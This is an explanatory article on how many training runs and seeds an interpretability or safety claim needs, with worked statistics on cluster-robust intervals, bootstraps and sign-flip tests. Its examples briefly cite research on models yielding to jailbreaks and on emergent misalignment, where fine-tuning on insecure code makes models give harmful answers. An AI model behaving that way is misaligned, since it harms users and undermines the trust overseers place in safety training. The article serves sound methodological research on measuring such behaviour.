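# How many training runs justify an interpretability or safety claim

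## Seeds, training runs and what a claim is about

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many small steps until it performs a task well. A training run is one complete execution of this procedure, and it produces one model. Runs usually start from random weights and go through the data in a random order, so two runs of the same procedure on the same data produce different models. These models tend to reach similar overall scores, but they can differ in which questions they get wrong and in the internal computations behind their answers. Research on AI safety and on interpretability (the study of those internal computations) often relies on a single model. How many runs a researcher needs depends on what they want to claim.

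Models trained from different seeds can score almost the same on ordinary tests but respond very differently to edited ones. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained language models of 26 million parameters on artificial documents. Each document gives a slot a value, later overwrites it, and ends with a question about the current value. The old value appears several times and the current one only once, so a model can answer every training document correctly by picking either the most recent value or the rarest one. To separate these rules, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the old value became the rare one while the right answer stayed the same. They then measured how often the edit pushed the model towards the rare value. For one setting trained from three seeds, the shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977, although all three models answered at least 99.9% of ordinary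 test questions correctly.

Someone who had only the third model would have concluded from 400 documents, with very high statistical significance, that this training makes models favour rare values, and someone who had only the first model would have concluded the opposite just as firmly. Testing more documents would not have corrected either conclusion, because each model really does behave as measured.

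### What a seed sets

A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, the routine a program uses to make random choices. It typically determines a model's initial weights (Bethard 2022, *We need to talk about random seeds*). It may also determine which examples go into each small batch of training data and which units are disabled by dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one unit. Training for image models often adds random crops and flips of the pictures. Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness because the model learns from its own randomly sampled attempts at a task, so a lucky early attempt changes what it learns from next.

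In practice, the "seed" may control only some of this randomness. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the seed changed the initial weights and dropout but not the order of the data, so the spread reported across its three runs is best read as a lower limit on the variation between runs. In *LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning for question answering, the seed set only the grouping and order of the training questions, so a second run on the identical training file still sampled different attempts. The second run's average score was 0.5333, against 0.5343 for the first, though two models with the same average can disagree on individual questions.

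### Why the same seed can give another model

A seed fixes the random draws only on a given kind of machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia graphics chip (GPU) and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. Rounding can also make results differ between machines. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used training library, therefore does not guarantee identical results across versions or platforms, even with identical seeds (*Reproducibility*, 2026).

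Training often amplifies errors this small. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed, changing only one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, one model was 41% accurate and the other 31%. Both finished near 90%, but runs with similar final accuracy still differed in their answers. Pairs of models with different initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images, and pairs that differed only through low-level GPU routines disagreed on 10.5%.

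Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also found that altering a single weight early in training makes otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect shrinks rapidly as training goes on, and networks that have already been through pretraining, the long first stage on general data, are orders of magnitude more stable. Fine-tuning, a shorter later stage on narrower data, may therefore vary less between runs than pretraining does, although Kwok and colleagues saw large differences between tasks. Pretraining itself gets no such protection: Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, reran a language model from its own seed and got models almost as different from the original as a new seed gives. (Jailbreaks are prompts that get round a model's refusals.)

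Engineers can remove these differences with some loss of speed. Donaghy and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can replay any step, bit for bit, on other hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. This is valuable for auditing, but repeating one run exactly doesn't show what a different seed would have given. Liao and Liang's runs also repeat exactly at a fixed seed, yet their results still differ across three seeds.

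### Seeds that leave the model as it is

Many studies use "seed" for randomness that enters after training. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), on language agents, reports "seed variance" from five passes over the same 200 tasks with the same trained models, so only the sampled text changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which tests ways of detecting misleading interpretability results, the seeds change things like how the prompts are split and where a fitted method starts. Such repeats are worth doing, since running the same code on a different GPU moved some of that study's scores by as much as 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they don't retrain the network under study, so they can't show whether a result would hold in a retrained copy.

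Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have their own training seeds, which are easily confused with those of the model being studied. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to interpret each feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with different seeds on one fixed language model, Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of the features matched. This result doesn't show whether a retrained Llama would contain the same features.

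Some studies retrain only the last stage. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its final stage with different seeds from one shared starting model, and states that the resulting spread does not measure variation in the full pipeline. Chang and colleagues separated the variation due to pretraining, safety training and sampling. For each of 25 datasets, they used three pretraining runs, gave each resulting model the same safety training under two further seeds, and sampled 20 answers per prompt from each of the 150 models.

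### Claims about a model and claims about a recipe

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that created it. They studied BERT, a Google language model that thousands of papers had examined, mostly through a few released copies. They trained 25 new copies and measured how closely each one's handling of pronouns followed real gender differences between occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, while accuracy on the same test hardly changed. A paper that tested a single copy could therefore have reported almost any figure in that range as a finding about BERT.

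A claim about a model concerns the one trained network that the researcher tested, while a claim about a recipe concerns the models that a training recipe produces, including ones nobody has trained yet. The training recipe is everything that determines the outcome except chance: data, architecture, procedure, settings and software. This framing closely follows *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026), which treats a single model as one sample from its recipe.

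A claim can be about one trained model or about the recipe that produced it, and neither kind is better. A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs evidence about that model, not about retrained copies. The claim that a dataset causes a behaviour is about a recipe, or something broader. Bethard objects that varying only the seed gives a "small biased slice" of the models an architecture can produce, because settings such as the learning rate could vary as well. That objection seems right for claims about architectures, but it does not apply to claims about a recipe, which hold those settings fixed by definition.

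Interpretability researchers must also decide what counts as the same finding in another model. A circuit is a set of model components and connections said to carry out a particular task. Researchers often look for one by disabling or swapping components and checking whether performance on the task changes. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, observes that most circuit analysis covers one model, often at one moment in its training. Many circuits consist of attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to later ones. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the label "layer 3, head 1" doesn't identify the same head in a retrained copy.

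Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes comparing other properties instead, such as what a head does, how deep it is in the network and when in training it appears. Trott tested this on "1-back" heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word), in nine seeds of each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. These heads emerged after roughly a thousand training steps in nearly every run, but their position varied more, so their timing generalises better across seeds.

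### Five kinds of claim

The table below separates five claims that are easy to confuse in papers. One of its examples involves a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, adding a "refusal" direction can make a model decline requests it would otherwise answer.

| Claim | Safety example | Interpretability example | Why its demand for runs differs |
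|---|---|---|---|
| This model does X | This chatbot complies with a certain jailbreak | This model copies names by means of a certain circuit | One run is enough, because the claim covers no other model |
| The recipe can produce X | Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly hostile | This training can produce a model that favours rare values | One clear case proves it; several runs without a case do not refute it |
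| Recipe A does X more than recipe B | Models trained on dataset A yield to jailbreaks more often | Larger models form 1-back heads earlier | The difference has to stand out from the variation between runs |
| A and B are equivalent | A cheaper safety training keeps refusal rates within one percentage point | A steering vector works equally well, within a stated margin, under two recipes | All the remaining uncertainty has to fit inside the margin |
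| Nearly every run does (or avoids) X | At most one run in twenty gives a faulty safety filter | Nearly every run develops a 1-back head | Only many runs can reveal a rare exception |

The same data can support one of these claims and leave another open. Emergent misalignment is the finding that fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested for it by comparing training on insecure and secure code in 12 open models, with two seeds each. In Llama-3.1-70B, the harm was statistically significant with one seed (2.06 points on a ten-point scale) but not with the other (0.99 points). This is decent evidence that the recipe can produce misalignment, but very little evidence of how often it does. Two of the 12 models showed the effect with both seeds, but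 two seeds are still weak evidence that it would appear in nearly every run.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that concluding recipe B is worse than recipe A because it scored lower assumes that training A again would give the same score. Chang and colleagues compared datasets by how vulnerable the resulting models were to jailbreaks. Comparisons using one model per dataset contradicted the ranking from all six models per dataset 23.4% of the time. A single seed can still be defensible for some measurements. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts one seed for a speed gain measured over repeated batches, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy.

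A small, non-significant difference does not prove equivalence. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe two training methods whose detection scores differed by less than 0.006, from two runs each. A formal test of whether the methods were equivalent to within 0.01 gave p = 0.33, far too high to conclude that they were.

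An average is also a poor guide to what nearly every run does. Choi and colleagues repeatedly trained one detector of false statements by language models. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required level, and several of those were close to guessing. Extra runs help only if each one allows a proper test. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) retested an interpretability finding on three retrained detectors. The finding replicated in one of them, by a rule fixed in advance. A key test had too few usable cases to be conclusive in the other two, so they count more as undecided than as contrary evidence.

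### Statistical terms

Two sources of uncertainty affect interpretability and safety claims. Prompt-level variance is the uncertainty in one model's score that comes from testing it on a finite set of prompts. Between-run variance is how much the true score differs among models trained by the same recipe. Testing on more prompts reduces only the prompt-level variance.

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over imagined repetitions of a study. For a share measured on 400 documents, it is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, as Liao and Liang report. Results from their three seeds spanned 0.879, about 35 times as much. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values around the estimate, and a 95% interval often extends about two standard errors each way. Coverage is how often the intervals made by a method contain the true value over repeated experiments.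 It should be 95% for a 95% interval, and if it is only 70%, the intervals are too narrow. The true value depends on the claim. For a claim about a model, it is that model's score over all relevant prompts, and for a claim about a recipe, it is commonly the average over all the models the recipe could produce. The same interval can therefore have good coverage for one of these values and terrible coverage for the other.

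The bootstrap estimates uncertainty from the observed data. The researcher draws results at random from the original sample, putting each back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recomputes the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the spread of the recomputed scores estimates how much the score would vary across repeated studies. The researcher must choose whether to redraw prompts, whole runs, or both, as Sellam and colleagues do.

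That choice depends on the design. In a nested design, each smaller unit belongs to only one larger unit, as when every run gets its own prompts. In a crossed design, every run answers the same prompts, as is usual with benchmarks, so one hard prompt can lower the scores of all runs. A study can combine the two, as Chang and colleagues did when they nested their safety-training runs within pretraining runs and crossed all 150 models with a single set of prompts.

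## Treating prompts or runs as the unit: naive and cluster-robust intervals

Training a model takes far more compute than prompting it, so a typical study has thousands of answers from a handful of models. The width of its confidence interval depends mostly on whether the researchers treat the answers or the models as the sample. Treating answers as the sample gives narrow intervals, which are right for claims about those particular models but often far too narrow for claims about the training recipe.

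### The variance of an average over runs

Suppose a researcher trains G models with one recipe and tests each on its own m prompts. A model's measured score differs from the recipe's average for two reasons. First, the model's true score lies above or below that average, by an amount whose variance across runs is the between-run variance, B. Second, the test used only m prompts. If single answers vary around the model's true score with variance W, the average of m independent answers has an error variance of W/m, which is the prompt-level variance of that model's score. The two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over G independent runs divides the sum by G:

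variance of the average = (B + W/m) / G

Even with unlimited prompts, the variance is still B/G, which only more runs can reduce. Knopov and Shvai prove this for AUROC, a common score for detectors. They also point out that the ordinary sample variance of the G run scores estimates B + W/m as a whole, so an interval based on those scores already includes the noise from the prompts, without separate estimates of B and W.

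Another way to look at the formula is through the intraclass correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), which measures how much two answers from the same run resemble each other. With it, the variance becomes

variance of the average = (B + W)/(Gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is what the variance would be if all Gm answers were independent. The factor in square brackets, the design effect, is how many times larger the actual variance is. It grows with m, so even a small correlation can greatly increase the variance when each run answers many prompts. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a well-known example using the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 states, about 387 per state. The correlation within states was only 0.032, but the correct standard errors for the effect of a state-level variable were 3.7 times as large as the default ones. With the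 same correlation and 1,000 prompts per run, they would be 5.7 times as large.

In a crossed design, the runs' scores are still independent once the prompts are fixed. Knopov and Shvai show that the same calculation therefore works for the recipe's average on those exact prompts. A claim about other prompts of the same kind needs a method that lets both runs and prompts vary.

### Five runs and three intervals

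Suppose five runs of a recipe each answer their own 1,000 prompts and give harmful answers to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16% of them. The average is 6%. Three common methods put very different 95% intervals around it:

| Method | Sample | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling all answers | 5,000 answers | 0.34 | 5.3 to 6.7% |
| t-interval on the run rates | 5 runs | 2.55 | −1.1 to 13.1% |
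| Percentile cluster bootstrap | 5 runs | 2.28 | 2.8 to 11.2% |

Pooling the answers gives 300 harmful ones out of 5,000, or 6%. The standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 5,000), or 0.34 percentage points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from about 5.3% to 6.7%. None of the five models has a harmful-answer rate inside this interval. A naive bootstrap gives almost the same interval, whether it resamples answers from the whole pool or separately within each run.

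The t-interval uses the standard deviation of the five rates, which is 5.7 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 2.55 points. Since five values give only a rough estimate of the spread, the multiplier is 2.776, from the t-distribution, instead of 1.96. The interval extends 7.1 points on each side of the mean.

Nearly all of this width comes from differences between runs. With 1,000 prompts per run, the rates have an average error variance of 0.5 squared points, while their observed variance is 32.5, so B is about 32. The intraclass correlation is about 0.056 and the design effect about 57, so the 5,000 answers give about as much precision as 88 answers, each from a separately trained model. Unlimited prompts would cut the standard error from 2.55 to 2.53 points, but five more runs with the same spread would cut it to 1.80. With the original five runs, using 100 prompts instead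 of 1,000 would raise the standard error only to about 2.7.

The t-interval goes below zero because it extends 7.1 points on each side of the average, and the average is smaller than that. The formula ignores that rates can't be negative. Cutting the interval off at zero does no harm, but a negative limit is a sign that the rates don't follow the bell curve the method assumes. With data like these, the upper limit is the bigger worry. If the researcher had trained only the first four models, the t-interval would have been 1.4 to 5.6%, which excludes 6%. For a recipe where one run in five goes badly, four runs will include no bad run 41% of the time, and the interval will then be low and narrow.

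Computing the interval on the log scale keeps its limits positive. The resulting interval is 1.7 to 12.0%, but it is for the geometric mean of 4.5%, which describes a typical run better than it describes the average. The geometric mean would be the wrong quantity for someone who cares about the total harm from many deployed models.

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole runs, five at a time, keeps all the answers from each run drawn, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages as the interval. It doesn't assume a bell curve. The limits can't fall outside the range of the observed rates, so neither can be negative.

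However, each draw misses the 16% run with probability 4/5, so (4/5)⁵ = 33% of the resamples leave it out and have averages around 3.5%. Another 41% include it once and average around 6%, and 20% include it twice and average around 8.5%. The bootstrap distribution therefore has several peaks. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, repeats a warning that a bootstrap distribution with more than one peak is probably a poor approximation to the actual distribution.

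The bootstrap interval is also narrower than the t-interval for two reasons that depend little on these particular rates. As Knopov and Shvai note, resampling n values understates the variance of their mean by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With five runs, this lowers the standard error from 2.55 to 2.28 points. The bootstrap percentiles also don't correct for estimating the spread from so few values, whereas the t-interval's multiplier of 2.776 does.

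The method breaks down with three runs. All three draws land on the lowest run with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The same is true of the highest run, so the interval extends from the lowest score to the highest. If run scores are symmetric around the true average, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains it only 75% of the time.

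*Commutator Memory* (2026), which studies ways of reading and steering language models, shows how much the choice of unit can change a result. It used 30 trials for each of six pairs, ten from each of three seeds. Resampling the trials gave intervals that excluded zero for all six pairs, but resampling the seeds did so for only three pairs. None of the estimates changed sign. The paper rightly treats the seed-level intervals as descriptive and calls three clusters too coarse for formal inference.

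For the five harmful-answer rates, the pooled interval is wrong if the claim is about the recipe. Of the other two intervals, the t-interval is more cautious, though its shape is clearly wrong. With so few runs, the list of rates is more informative than either interval, because it shows that one model gave harmful answers three times as often as the next worst.

### When the naive bootstrap is right

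The naive bootstrap is correct for a different question, namely how these five models would do on more prompts of the same kind. A company needs to know this when choosing which of them to release. The fifth model's rate is 16%, with an interval of about 14 to 18%, and exceeds the fourth model's rate by 11 percentage points, give or take 2.6. More training runs would not make either estimate more certain.

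Knopov and Shvai likewise call the naive interval valid for comparing two fixed trained models. They also show that it fails for comparing training methods, because its width doesn't depend on the between-run variance and adding runs only makes it narrower. Papers can avoid confusion by stating what they hold fixed. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) does this for three trained scoring models. It reports one set of intervals labeled as conditional on those three models, and a wider set that also resamples the seeds. Both sets exclude zero, but the paper notes that it estimates the variation between seeds from only three points.

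The naive interval is sometimes about right for the recipe, because the runs hardly differ. If the five rates had been 5.1, 5.4, 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0%, their standard error would have been 0.35 points, almost the same as the pooled 0.34. Testing each model on 1,000 prompts would produce roughly that much variation between the rates on its own. A researcher has to train several models to find out whether the runs differ this little, so a single run can't justify assuming that they do.

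### Cluster-robust standard errors

Studies often need more than an average, for example to compare several recipes, adjust for the type of prompt, or handle runs with different numbers of usable answers. Researchers then usually fit a regression, which estimates how the outcome depends on several variables at once. Cluster-robust standard errors allow answers from the same run to be correlated in any way, as long as different runs are independent. Economists routinely use them for people grouped by state, school or firm.

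The standard formula is known as the sandwich:

V = (X′X)⁻¹ × [Σ X_g′ u_g u_g′ X_g] × (X′X)⁻¹

X contains the explanatory variables, with one row per answer. X_g contains the rows from run g, and u_g contains their residuals (observed minus fitted values). The sum is over runs. The outer terms, called the "bread", come from ordinary regression. The middle term adds up the residuals within each run before squaring, so that errors in the same direction accumulate instead of being treated as independent.

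In the simplest case this gives a familiar result. To estimate only an average, X is a column of ones, so X′X is the total number of answers, Gm. The residuals of run g add up to m times the difference between its score and the overall average. Squaring these sums, adding them up and dividing by (Gm)² makes m cancel:

V = Σ (score of run g − overall average)² / G²

Software usually multiplies V by G/(G − 1) because residuals are on average smaller than the true errors. The result is the sample variance of the run scores divided by G. For the five harmful-answer rates, the squared differences add up to 130, so V is 130/25 = 5.2. Multiplying by 5/4 gives 6.5, whose square root is the same 2.55 points as before. When every run answers the same number of prompts, the cluster-robust standard error for an average is therefore the standard error of the run means, which can be computed from one score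 per run without the matrices.

The researcher still has to decide what counts as a cluster. MacKinnon and colleagues advise never clustering more finely than the level at which the treatment was assigned. In training experiments, the treatment is whatever differs between the recipes. Chang and colleagues had six models for each pretraining dataset, but these came from three pretraining runs and so count as only three independent units. If a study varies only the fine-tuning and starts every run from one pretrained model, each fine-tuning run can be a unit, but the claim then covers only fine-tuning from that model.

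Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a run, need the same care. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld the training signal for particular skills and later restored it. They measured how much further training the models needed in 312 continued runs. These runs all started from checkpoints of 27 original runs, so the researchers gave each original run its own term in the analysis to avoid treating the 312 as unrelated.

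### Corrections for few runs

The theory behind the sandwich formula assumes a large number of clusters. With few clusters, the estimated variance tends to be too small and varies a lot from sample to sample, so tests find effects that don't exist. Cameron and Miller write that "few" can mean anything from fewer than 20 to fewer than 50, even when the clusters are equal in size. MacKinnon and colleagues say that no number is safe in general, since 20 can be enough in very favourable cases and 200 can be too few in bad ones.

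Most training studies have far fewer than 20 runs, but unlike someone studying states or firms, a researcher can give every run the same number of prompts and every recipe the same number of runs. This helps because very unequal clusters are one of the main reasons cluster-robust intervals become unreliable.

The easiest fix is to use the t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. The multiplier for a 95% interval is then 12.7 for two runs, 4.30 for three, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. Much of the benefit of going from two runs to five comes from the drop in this multiplier.

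For an average over equally tested runs, this correction is exact if the run scores are normally distributed. Adding more prompts can't make the scores normal. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that proofs for a few large clusters generally rely on the errors within a cluster averaging out as it grows. A shift that affects every answer from a run, which is what B measures, doesn't average out. The run scores themselves therefore have to be roughly normal, and in the example they weren't.

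Comparisons between recipes need a further correction. Each run pulls the fitted average for its recipe towards itself, which makes its own residuals too small. Bell and McCaffrey's correction enlarges the residuals to compensate. With three runs for each of two recipes and equal numbers of prompts per run, the most common sandwich formula gives on average only about 80% of the correct variance. The first Bell–McCaffrey version gives 100%, and a second, more conservative version gives 125%. All three agree for a simple average over runs with equal numbers of prompts, so the correction only matters in more complicated designs. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the conservative version usually gives the most reliable tests.

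Bell and McCaffrey also replace G − 1 with degrees of freedom calculated from the design. If a researcher compares two runs of a new recipe with ten of an old one, G − 1 is 11, but their method gives about 1.4 degrees of freedom. It is this low because two runs give only a very rough estimate of how much the new recipe varies, and the ten old runs don't improve that estimate.

The extreme case is a single run of the new recipe compared with many runs of the old. The estimated average for the new recipe is then just that run's average, so the run's residuals sum to zero and add nothing to the estimated variance. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. Training more baseline models doesn't solve this, and the cautious Bell–McCaffrey version can't be computed because it requires leaving out each run in turn, including the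 only new one.

The third repair is the wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed in 2008. It fits the regression assuming that the hypothesis under test is true, say that two recipes have the same average, and takes the residuals. For each run, it flips a coin and either keeps all of that run's residuals or reverses all their signs. It then builds an artificial dataset from the results, computes the t-statistic and repeats the process from the coin flips. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as extreme as the real one.

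Because every run stays in every artificial dataset, this method avoids resamples that leave out an important run. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend it for almost all clustered regressions, and the original simulations suggested that it works with as few as five clusters. *The Wild Bootstrap with a Small Number of Large Clusters*, by Canay, Santos and Shaikh, gives demanding conditions under which a version of the method is valid when clusters are few but large. The clusters must be similar to each other, and the dependence within them must be limited. A shared run effect exceeds those limits unless its distribution happens to be symmetric.

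It also does badly when only one or two runs come from the new recipe. The sandwich formula then finds effects too often, whereas this method hardly ever finds one, even when it is real. With G runs, the coin flips have only 2^G possible outcomes, which is 32 for five runs. Drawing the multiplier from six values instead of two raises this to 7,776, which makes the p-values finer, but the data still come from five runs.

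### The smallest possible p-value

The sign-flip test has a limited number of sign patterns, which sets a minimum for its p-value. Suppose a researcher trains recipes A and B from the same n seeds and takes the difference in score for each seed. If the choice of recipe has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test lists all 2^n ways of assigning signs to the observed differences and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. *Multiple testing* (2026) illustrates the test with measurements Charles Darwin collected, which the statistician Ronald Fisher used when he introduced it. Six of Darwin's differences give 64 patterns, and the full set of 15 gives 32,768.

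The real pattern always counts, and so does its mirror image, whose average is equally large in the opposite direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2^n. With five pairs this is 0.0625, so the test can't reach 0.05, however large and consistent the effect. With six pairs it can reach 0.031.

If the runs aren't paired, a permutation test can reassign the labels "A" and "B" among all the runs instead. There are more ways to do this, so the floor is lower:

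| Runs per recipe | Smallest p, paired sign-flip test | Smallest p, unpaired permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0022 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.00016 |

Four runs per recipe are enough to reach 0.05 without pairing, while a paired test needs six. Pairing is still worthwhile when it removes a lot of shared variation, for example when each pair starts from the same pretrained model. Using the same seed for two different recipes may remove very little, because training quickly amplifies small changes.

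These floors are easy to get wrong. The first draft of *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with eight cases, stated that five wins and no losses would be significant, but a review of the draft found that it takes six. The paper also corrected the mistake of describing the floor as a statement about power, the probability of detecting a real effect. A floor below 0.05 only makes a significant result possible. If recipe A beats B in 80% of pairs, all six pairs in a six-pair study will favour A only 26% of the time, so a test that only counts wins will miss the effect in most studies of that size.

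The floor also affects intervals. A 95% interval from a sign-flip test contains every value the test doesn't reject at 0.05. With five pairs the test can't reject any value, so the interval contains them all. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) had five blocks of data for some comparisons. For those, it states that no 95% interval exists and reports the individual values.

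Testing several hypotheses further raises the number of runs needed. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. It treats each combination of a seed and a data split as one unit, and adjusts its p-values for the number of tests. Under the usual adjustment, at least one of two tests has to reach 0.025, which requires at least seven pairs (the smallest possible p-value is then 0.016). For ten tests, at least one has to reach 0.005, which requires at least nine pairs. For the paper's one-sided tests, the smallest possible p-value is half as large, but a one-sided test is only fair if the researchers chose the direction beforehand.

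The units must also match the claim. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) applies the sign-flip test to eight groups of inputs, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.0078. Groups of inputs are suitable units for comparing two particular networks, but for a claim about a training recipe, eight groups tested on one model still count as one run.

A t-test has no such floor, so it can find significance with three runs. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested methods for training language models on their own answers, and counted how many of 175 problems each model newly solved or newly failed. With one method, called STaR, three seeds had net gains of 8, 6 and 12 problems. A t-test on these gives p = 0.04 and an interval of about 1 to 16 problems, while the sign-flip test can't go below 0.25. The t-test has more power only because it assumes that run scores follow a bell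 curve, which three values are too few to confirm. With the other method, majority voting, the net changes were +9, −10 and −6, and the t-interval goes from −27 to +23. The paper reported the spread across seeds rather than pooling them into a single p-value, which seems right for both methods.

Sign-flip tests give exact p-values if the recipe makes no difference at all, or if the differences are symmetric around zero. If one recipe is usually slightly better but occasionally terrible, the two recipes can have the same average harmful-answer rate, but the differences are lopsided and the p-value is only approximate. This is a realistic worry in safety research, where the occasional terrible run may matter more than the average.

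When a study has too few runs to reach significance, it can still set a minimum effect size in advance and check whether the data reach it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this where few permutations are possible, and treats the permutation test as supporting evidence. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) is stricter, allowing a claim of improvement only if a bootstrap interval lies above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05. With five or fewer pairs, this rule in effect forbids any claim. That is sensible for small gains in accuracy, but it could delay a warning about a dangerous model.

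### Pairs that share a run

Interpretability studies often measure how similar two runs are, for example by the share of features or circuit components that match. The 45 pairs formed by ten runs are not independent, because each run belongs to nine of them. One unusual run therefore lowers the similarity in a fifth of the pairs. At most five pairs can be chosen so that no two share a run.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the similarity of two runs is an overall average, plus a contribution from each of the two runs, plus a remainder that is specific to the pair. If the contributions have variance A and the remainders have variance E, the average over all pairs of G runs has variance

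4A/G + 2E/(G(G − 1))

Treating the pairs as independent would give a variance of (2A + E) divided by the number of pairs, G(G − 1)/2. When the remainders are small, this is too low by a factor of G − 1, so with ten runs the standard error would be a third of the correct value. The two calculations agree when the run contributions are negligible, but that would need to be checked.

The remedy is to resample runs and keep the pairs they form. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this with 11 different language models. They tested whether interpretability tools such as a refusal direction still work when transferred from one model to another, in all 110 source-target pairs. Their bootstrap draws models and weights each pair by how often it drew the source and the target. The resulting intervals were two to three times as wide as intervals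 that treated the 110 pairs as independent.

Comparisons between recipes can hide the same dependence. Five runs of recipe A and five of recipe B give 25 pairwise differences, but these come from only ten models. If a study compares five runs of A with a single run of B, all five differences share the same baseline score, so A may win all five comparisons only because that one run of B happened to score badly.

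## Modelling runs and prompts together: hierarchical methods

A t-interval on run scores covers the uncertainty about new training runs, but when every run answers the same prompts, it leaves out the uncertainty about other prompts. Hierarchical methods treat both runs and prompts as samples, so they can support claims about new runs on new prompts. Some also estimate how much uncertainty comes from each source, which helps a researcher decide whether to train more models or write more prompts.

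### This benchmark or all prompts of its kind

Suppose models from recipe A resist a set of 200 jailbreak prompts more often than models from recipe B. A researcher could claim that A is safer on these prompts, or that it is safer against jailbreaks of this kind. Knopov and Shvai show how the first claim can be true and the second false. If the prompts happen to suit A, every run of A gets the same advantage, so more runs don't reduce it and it doesn't show up in the spread between runs. A thousand runs per recipe would measure the difference on these prompts almost exactly, but could still give the wrong answer for jailbreaks of this kind.

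If the prompts are a random sample from a larger pool, resampling them shows roughly how large such an advantage could be, but not whether the pool resembles what real attackers write. Knopov and Shvai say that determining this requires several benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise.

Retraining doesn't add test cases either. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) tested predictions of lesion size in medical scans on data from only 26 patients. It used repeated seeds to check that training was stable, but resampled patients for its confidence intervals.

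According to Future Ethics, a report by the US standards agency NIST criticises AI evaluations for confusing accuracy on a benchmark's own questions with accuracy in general, and for using intervals that don't match the kind of accuracy they report. Accuracy on the benchmark's own questions is enough for checking whether a new recipe still passes a fixed list of tests. Claims about jailbreaks usually need to hold for prompts outside the benchmark, since attackers can write new ones.

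### Splitting the variance by source

A mixed-effects model describes each score as a sum of effects:

y_spk = μ + a_s + b_p + c_sp + e_spk

Here y_spk is the score of run s on its k-th attempt at prompt p, and μ is the average over all runs and prompts. The run effect a_s is how much better run s does than the average run, and the prompt effect b_p is how much easier prompt p is than the average prompt. The run-by-prompt effect c_sp is how much better run s does on prompt p than those two effects would suggest. The last term is the random variation from sampling a single answer.

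The average μ is a fixed quantity. The other terms are random effects, which the model treats as independent draws from distributions with variances B, P, I and E. If G runs each answer the same m prompts K times, then

variance of the average = B/G + P/m + I/(Gm) + E/(GmK)

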